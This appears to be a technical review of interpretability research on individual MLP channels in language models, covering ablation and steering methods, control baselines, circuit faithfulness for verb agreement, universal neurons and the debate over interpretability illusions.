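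A channel whose writer points along its linear reader strengthens the direction it reads if its gate's input is positive and weakens it if that input is negative. With a linear input of 2, for example, a gate input of 4 gives an activation of 7.9, while a gate input of −1.28 gives −0.56. Each closed channel (one with a negative gate input) subtracts only a little, but there are many of them. On average, the next gated layer subtracts 15% to 46% of a direction's size in the stream, although it amplifies a fifth to a third of directions. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of Swish, neighbouring layers stopped cancelling each other's output.

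The same study found that the middle layers of OPT-1.3B don't counteract the previous layer's output at all, so we can't assume that the suppression by OPT's token detectors is typical of its channels.

### Weights without frequencies

A channel's weights show what it could respond to, but how often it responds also depends on which streams occur in practice. Each of OPT's dead channels still has a writer and therefore a vocabulary list, but the list doesn't show that the channel never activates. A channel's precision and recall for a word or a position also depend on which streams occur, so weights alone can't give them.

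Even a strong geometric relationship between a channel's weights can suggest the wrong behaviour. Gerstner and Schütze found that one channel in OLMo-7B was often positively active on real text, typically at punctuation before words such as "meanwhile" and "instead". One would expect positive activations to be rare, because the channel's gate reader and linear reader point in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.72), which should give the two inputs opposite signs most of the time.

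## Removing and changing channels

A channel can track a label perfectly and still make no difference to the model's predictions. Its contribution may be too small to matter, later layers may cancel it, or other channels may supply the same information. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites a check of the descriptions GPT-4 wrote for channels in GPT-2 XL. Some channels' activations correlated strongly with a concept, yet changing those activations had little or no effect on tasks that involve the concept. To learn whether a channel matters, researchers have to change its activation while the model runs and see how the output changes.

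### What to put in a channel's place

Zero ablation sets the channel's activation to zero and leaves the other channels alone. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses this method. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over a dataset. Steering changes the activation's strength, for example by multiplying it by a number $\alpha$.

Suppose a position channel has an activation of 4 at the first 50 positions of every text and 0 at the next 50. The methods change it as follows:

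| | Position 20 | Position 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation, one average for all positions | 2 | 2 |
| Mean ablation, a separate average for each position | 4 | 0 |
| Steering with $\alpha = 2$ | 8 | 0 |

Zero ablation makes every position look like the second half of the text, so it replaces the information with a wrong value. Zeroing the *Darkness Visible* channel that marks clause boundaries by being inactive would cause the same problem, because it would mark a boundary at every token.

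Replacing the channel's activation with its average over all positions sets it to 2, a value it never has in practice, and later layers may respond in ways that have little to do with their normal behaviour. Using a separate average for each position changes nothing, so a perfect position channel would seem useless. Steering pushes the channel outside its normal range at position 20, and multiplication can't switch it on at position 70 because its value there is zero.

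The choice of replacement matters in real models too. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) replaced the activations of larger and larger random sets of attention units (not MLP channels) in OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B. Setting each unit to the peak of its activation distribution did the least damage, and using the mean or zero did slightly more. Random resampling did by far the most damage.

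Ablation can also miss an effect that steering reveals. Antverg and Belinkov could usually remove about 400 of the 768 dimensions of a word representation in layer 2 without increasing the error rate. For Spanish gender, removing 50 highly ranked dimensions caused errors on 1% of words. Shifting the values of the same 50 dimensions caused errors on 49%, and for 37% the model produced the right word with the wrong gender.

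### Controls and duplicates

A large enough intervention will damage almost any behaviour, so the damage needs a baseline, usually the damage from removing the same number of random channels. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) compared units it had linked to syntax with five random sets. Removing the syntactic units from both attention and MLP layers lowered accuracy by about 3%.

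Random channels are a weak control if most of them are nearly inactive, because removing such channels has little effect. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) therefore also used control sets of channels that were as active as the ones being tested. The study covers audio-language models that judge from speech whether someone has a cognitive impairment. Removing 0.5% of the MLP channels shifted these judgements much more than removing random channels from the same layers. However, only 7 of the 24 sets tested passed on both main measures. Steering along the average difference between the two diagnoses did no better than steering in random directions of the same length.

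Some channels matter for nearly everything a model does. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a few "keystone" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose removal makes the model collapse on four benchmarks. The researchers had to remove nearly 10% of the model to bring all four scores down to zero with random neurons. Removing a keystone neuron would do more damage than removing a random one, whatever its label, so a test of specialisation must also measure the effect of removal where the label doesn't apply.

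*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) compares the effects of removing neurons at two places in the same input. In a model that fills in number puzzles, certain final-layer neurons each seem to commit the model to filling a particular cell. The researchers collected 1,000 puzzle states in which two cells each had only one possible digit, and mean-ablated the neuron or neurons for one of them. The correct digit's score fell by 11.4 at that cell and rose by 0.66 at the other. Removing a token detector that matters only for its own word should produce a similar contrast.

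Removing a channel may not change the prediction if other channels duplicate its effect. Suppose " an" leads the other predictions by 4 points, and two channels each add 3 points to that lead. Removing either one leaves " an" ahead by 1, so the prediction stays the same. Removing both puts it 2 points behind. The six "an" channels that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B behave roughly this way. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a similar case in a network with a special MLP design. Removing one unit that distinguishes function words from content words changed the predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a logarithmic unit of loss), which the paper attributes to many other units carrying the same distinction.

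### Two hundred channels for "has" or "have"

Arora and colleagues avoid the problem of duplicates by testing many channels at once. They look for a circuit, which here means a small set of channels that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task. Their main task is subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". In the paired sentence, the subject is "secretary" and the model should prefer "has".

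The benchmark has four sentence types, two of which contain relative clauses. For each type, the researchers used 300 pairs to choose the channels and another 40 to test them. Their measure, $m$, is the score of the correct verb minus the score of the other form. They then computed

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{E[m(C)-m(\varnothing)]}{E[m(M)-m(\varnothing)]},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{E[m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)]}{E[m(M)-m(\varnothing)]}$$

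where $m(M)$ is the result for the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ the result with every channel mean-ablated. For $m(C)$, they mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, and for $m(\bar C)$ they mean-ablated only the circuit itself.

Suppose the correct verb leads by 4 points in the intact model and by 0.5 with every channel ablated. If the circuit alone gives a lead of 3.65, its faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives a lead of 0.85, its completeness is (0.85 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

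Removing every possible set of channels would take far too long, so Arora and colleagues estimate each channel's importance from gradients:

$$\text{score}(v)=\Delta v\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

$\Delta v$ is the difference in the channel's activation between the two paired sentences, and the gradient measures how much $m$ changes when the activation changes slightly. A channel whose activation differs by 2 and whose gradient is 0.3 scores 0.6. The circuit consists of the channels with the highest scores.

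The researchers compared two ways to compute the gradient. Integrated Gradients averages it over steps between the two activations, ten in this study. RelP temporarily treats the model's nonlinear parts as constants, so it needs only one backward pass. This simplification affects only which channels are chosen, because the tests of faithfulness and completeness use the original model.

The researchers found the hundredfold advantage of channels over MLP-output coordinates using Integrated Gradients. With this method, circuits built from SAE features were still somewhat smaller than those built from channels. RelP closed that gap, and about 200 channels then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The advantage over MLP outputs also held in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where the researchers used a different family of SAEs.

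Individual channels therefore explain this behaviour much better than one would expect if every channel were an uninterpretable mixture. Results for arithmetic are similar. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that about 1% of neurons were enough to solve 80% of addition prompts when all the others were mean-ablated. It also found that removing some neurons raised the correct answer's average lead but lowered accuracy, probably because the lead grew a lot on a few prompts and not on others. Arora and colleagues' measure also averages the lead, so it can hide such differences.

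### Why these circuits say little about position or identity

The 200 nodes may represent fewer than 200 distinct channels, because Arora and colleagues count a channel at two token positions as two nodes. In a larger circuit of 500 nodes for sentences like the one about secretaries, channel 12,056 in layer 19 appears at the subject, the preposition and the last noun, so the circuit has fewer distinct channels than nodes. The channel's importance also differs at each place (0.151, 0.037 and 0.091), so a high score at one token doesn't make it a detector for that position.

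The 200 nodes are also enough only to choose between "has" and "have", not to produce the whole prediction. Mean ablation sets every channel outside the circuit to its average for sentences of this type, so those channels can still supply what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb should come next.

This scoring rule can't detect channels that depend only on position. If two paired sentences have the same number of tokens, such a channel has the same activation in both, so its $\Delta v$ and score are zero however much the model relies on it. Mean ablation can't detect it either, because that method uses a separate average for each node, as in the fourth row of the table of interventions. The scoring rule also excludes any detector for "near", since that word occurs in both sentences.

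Arora and colleagues also ran a version without paired sentences, in which they tried both replacing $\Delta v$ with the full activation and zero ablation. Channels kept their advantage in this version. A search for position channels would need this kind of set-up, although it would still miss any channel that raises the scores of both verb forms equally.

A channel can have a role in the circuit without having a single meaning across all text. Channel 12,056 is negative at plural subjects in English, which suits the task. It is positive, less cleanly, at what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Another channel in the circuit is positive at the end of English phrases that join two names with "and", and negative at plural nouns and verbs in other languages. Plurality may connect these triggers, but someone who saw only the English task would not know about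 most of them. In any case, the task depends on grammatical number, which many different words share.

### From Dallas to Austin

The researchers' other main example requires two steps of reasoning. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The researchers traced the circuit for this question and found 257 channels. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

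They then steered each group, using one multiplier between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" changed the model's top prediction, and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Because they could choose the multiplier, it would be useful to know how often random groups of equally active channels change the prediction under the same search.

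One channel in layer 23 had a consistent effect across a larger set of 50 questions. Its description is roughly the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases by scaling the channel's activation between zero and twice its normal value. This is good evidence that a single channel can have a large effect on the model's answers to a particular kind of prompt.

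Each group is named for what its channels do in this question, which can differ a lot from the channels' general descriptions. For example, one channel in the Dallas group responds primarily to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'". It would be a mistake to count either as a token detector for the city in its group's name.

### Removing universal channels

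Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, removed a much larger group: the universal channels, which are active on the same inputs in separately trained models. They studied five GPT-2 Small models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, using 5 million tokens. With the same threshold as Gurnee and colleagues, they found that 4.74% of channels were universal at the first checkpoint, 5.56% at the second and 5.71% at the third. More than 80% of the universal channels remained universal at the later checkpoints.

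At each checkpoint, the researchers set all the universal channels to zero and measured the increase in loss and the KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities moved. Both rose substantially. When they instead removed all the non-universal channels, both barely changed. (The paper charts the loss increases without giving exact values.)

The weak part of this experiment is its control, which removes all the other channels, about 94% of the total, instead of a random set of the same size. If the result is right, GPT-2 Small could lose around 34,800 of its 36,864 MLP channels with little effect on its predictions. That is hard to believe, especially as *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* reports that Llama collapsed completely when nearly 10% of its neurons were removed at random. The models and the kinds of units differ, but the finding needs replication before anyone relies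 on it. A better control would remove about 2,100 random channels from the same layers, matched for activity.

Removing the universal channels in the first layer had by far the largest effect. This may be evidence that they track token identity, because most of the recurring word channels that Gurnee and colleagues found are in the first two layers. But every later layer depends on the first, so damage there can spread the furthest. The test also removed all of a layer's universal channels together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the word channels.

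### An older test of name position

An experiment on GPT-2 from 2024 comes closer to position, although its label is a relative one. The task uses sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went out, Tom gave the keys to", where the answer is the name that occurs only once. The label is whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Wu and colleagues looked for a direction $v$ that carries this information. For two sentences with activations $u_A$ and $u_B$, they replaced

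$$u_A \;\leftarrow\; u_A + \big((u_B-u_A)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

which copies the value along $v$ from sentence B into sentence A and leaves everything else unchanged. They trained $v$ to make the model switch names whenever the copied label called for it, and then counted how often it did.

At the layer where the label was clearest, this worked 70% of the time in the residual stream but only 4% of the time in the MLP activations. The success rate was about 0% at the MLP inputs and outputs. It was 11% in the residual stream entering that layer and 48% in the layer's attention output, so attention seems to supply most of the information.

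The zero at the MLP input means that changing what the MLP receives doesn't change the model's answer. The information could still be there, since the MLP reads from the same stream. The direction $v$ could have been any single channel, so if training found the best direction, no single channel in that layer could do much better than 4%. The result covers one yes/no label in one small model and doesn't rule out channels for absolute position.

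In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already run this kind of experiment and warned that a direction in the MLP activations can appear causal when the layer doesn't perform the computation being studied. When they gave the layer random weights, they still found a direction that lowered the correct name's lead, and by more than the direction from the trained layer did.

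A toy network shows how this can happen. For an input $x$, its three channels have activations $x$, 0 and $x$ and output weights 0, 2 and 1, so the output is $x$ and comes entirely from the third channel. Suppose we run the network on 1 and, along the direction that mixes the first two channels equally, copy in the value from a run on 5. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. The intervention appears to work only because it activates the second channel, which is 0 for every input when the network runs normally.

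Copying one channel at a time avoids this problem. Only the third channel then has any effect.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" for such cases, which they see as facts about the geometry of the representation. They show that the proposed test for illusions would reject the third channel, which everyone agrees is the real carrier. They also object to how the effect is measured. If the intervention lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the name's lead in logits halves, which counts as a 50% effect even though the model still gives the same answer.

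### Token detectors and position channels

No published study seems to have removed the token detectors or position channels described in *Neurons in Large Language Models* and compared the damage with that from removing matched controls, so their causal role is untested. Studies that select channels by their effects don't test it either. For example, *Emergent Specialization* identifies neurons that strongly influence predictions of rare tokens, but this concerns the token that comes next, not the one that activates the neuron.

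The nearest test uses SAE features. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that are active for one word and its variants. They set these features to zero in seven combinations of model and SAE, with 208 layers in total. In 178 of those layers, removing a feature lowered the score of its own token by a statistically significant amount.

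The typical effect was small. For nouns other than names, which made up about half of the features, the score fell by 0.063 on average, and only 13% of these features changed it by more than 0.1, but for numbers and digits it fell by 0.522 on average. With one family of SAEs, the token's rank returned to within a factor of two of its original value 96% to 98% of the time.

The choice of features also partly determines the direction of the effect. For these experiments, Cho and colleagues chose features whose output direction resembles the token's embedding. GPT-2 and Gemma use the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so removing such a direction tends to lower the token's score.

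Removing OPT's token detectors should have the opposite effect. Most of them suppress the word that activates them, so removing the "school" detector should raise the score of " school" immediately after that word. One could test this by zeroing the detector at " school" and comparing the change in score with the change from zeroing an equally active channel in the same layer, and with the change after other words. Average loss would be the wrong measure because each word is such a small share of the text. If a word makes up 1 in 10,000 tokens and removing its detector raises the loss by 0.5 nats each time, the average loss rises by only 0.00005 nats.

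Position channels could also be tested by steering them within their normal range. In the small OPT models, one could give all the oscillating channels in a layer the activations they normally have 100 tokens later, while leaving the text and the position vectors unchanged. If later layers use these channels for position information, attention heads that depend on position should behave as though the token had moved. Shifting an equally active set of channels that don't track position would show how much of the change comes from the disturbance alone.
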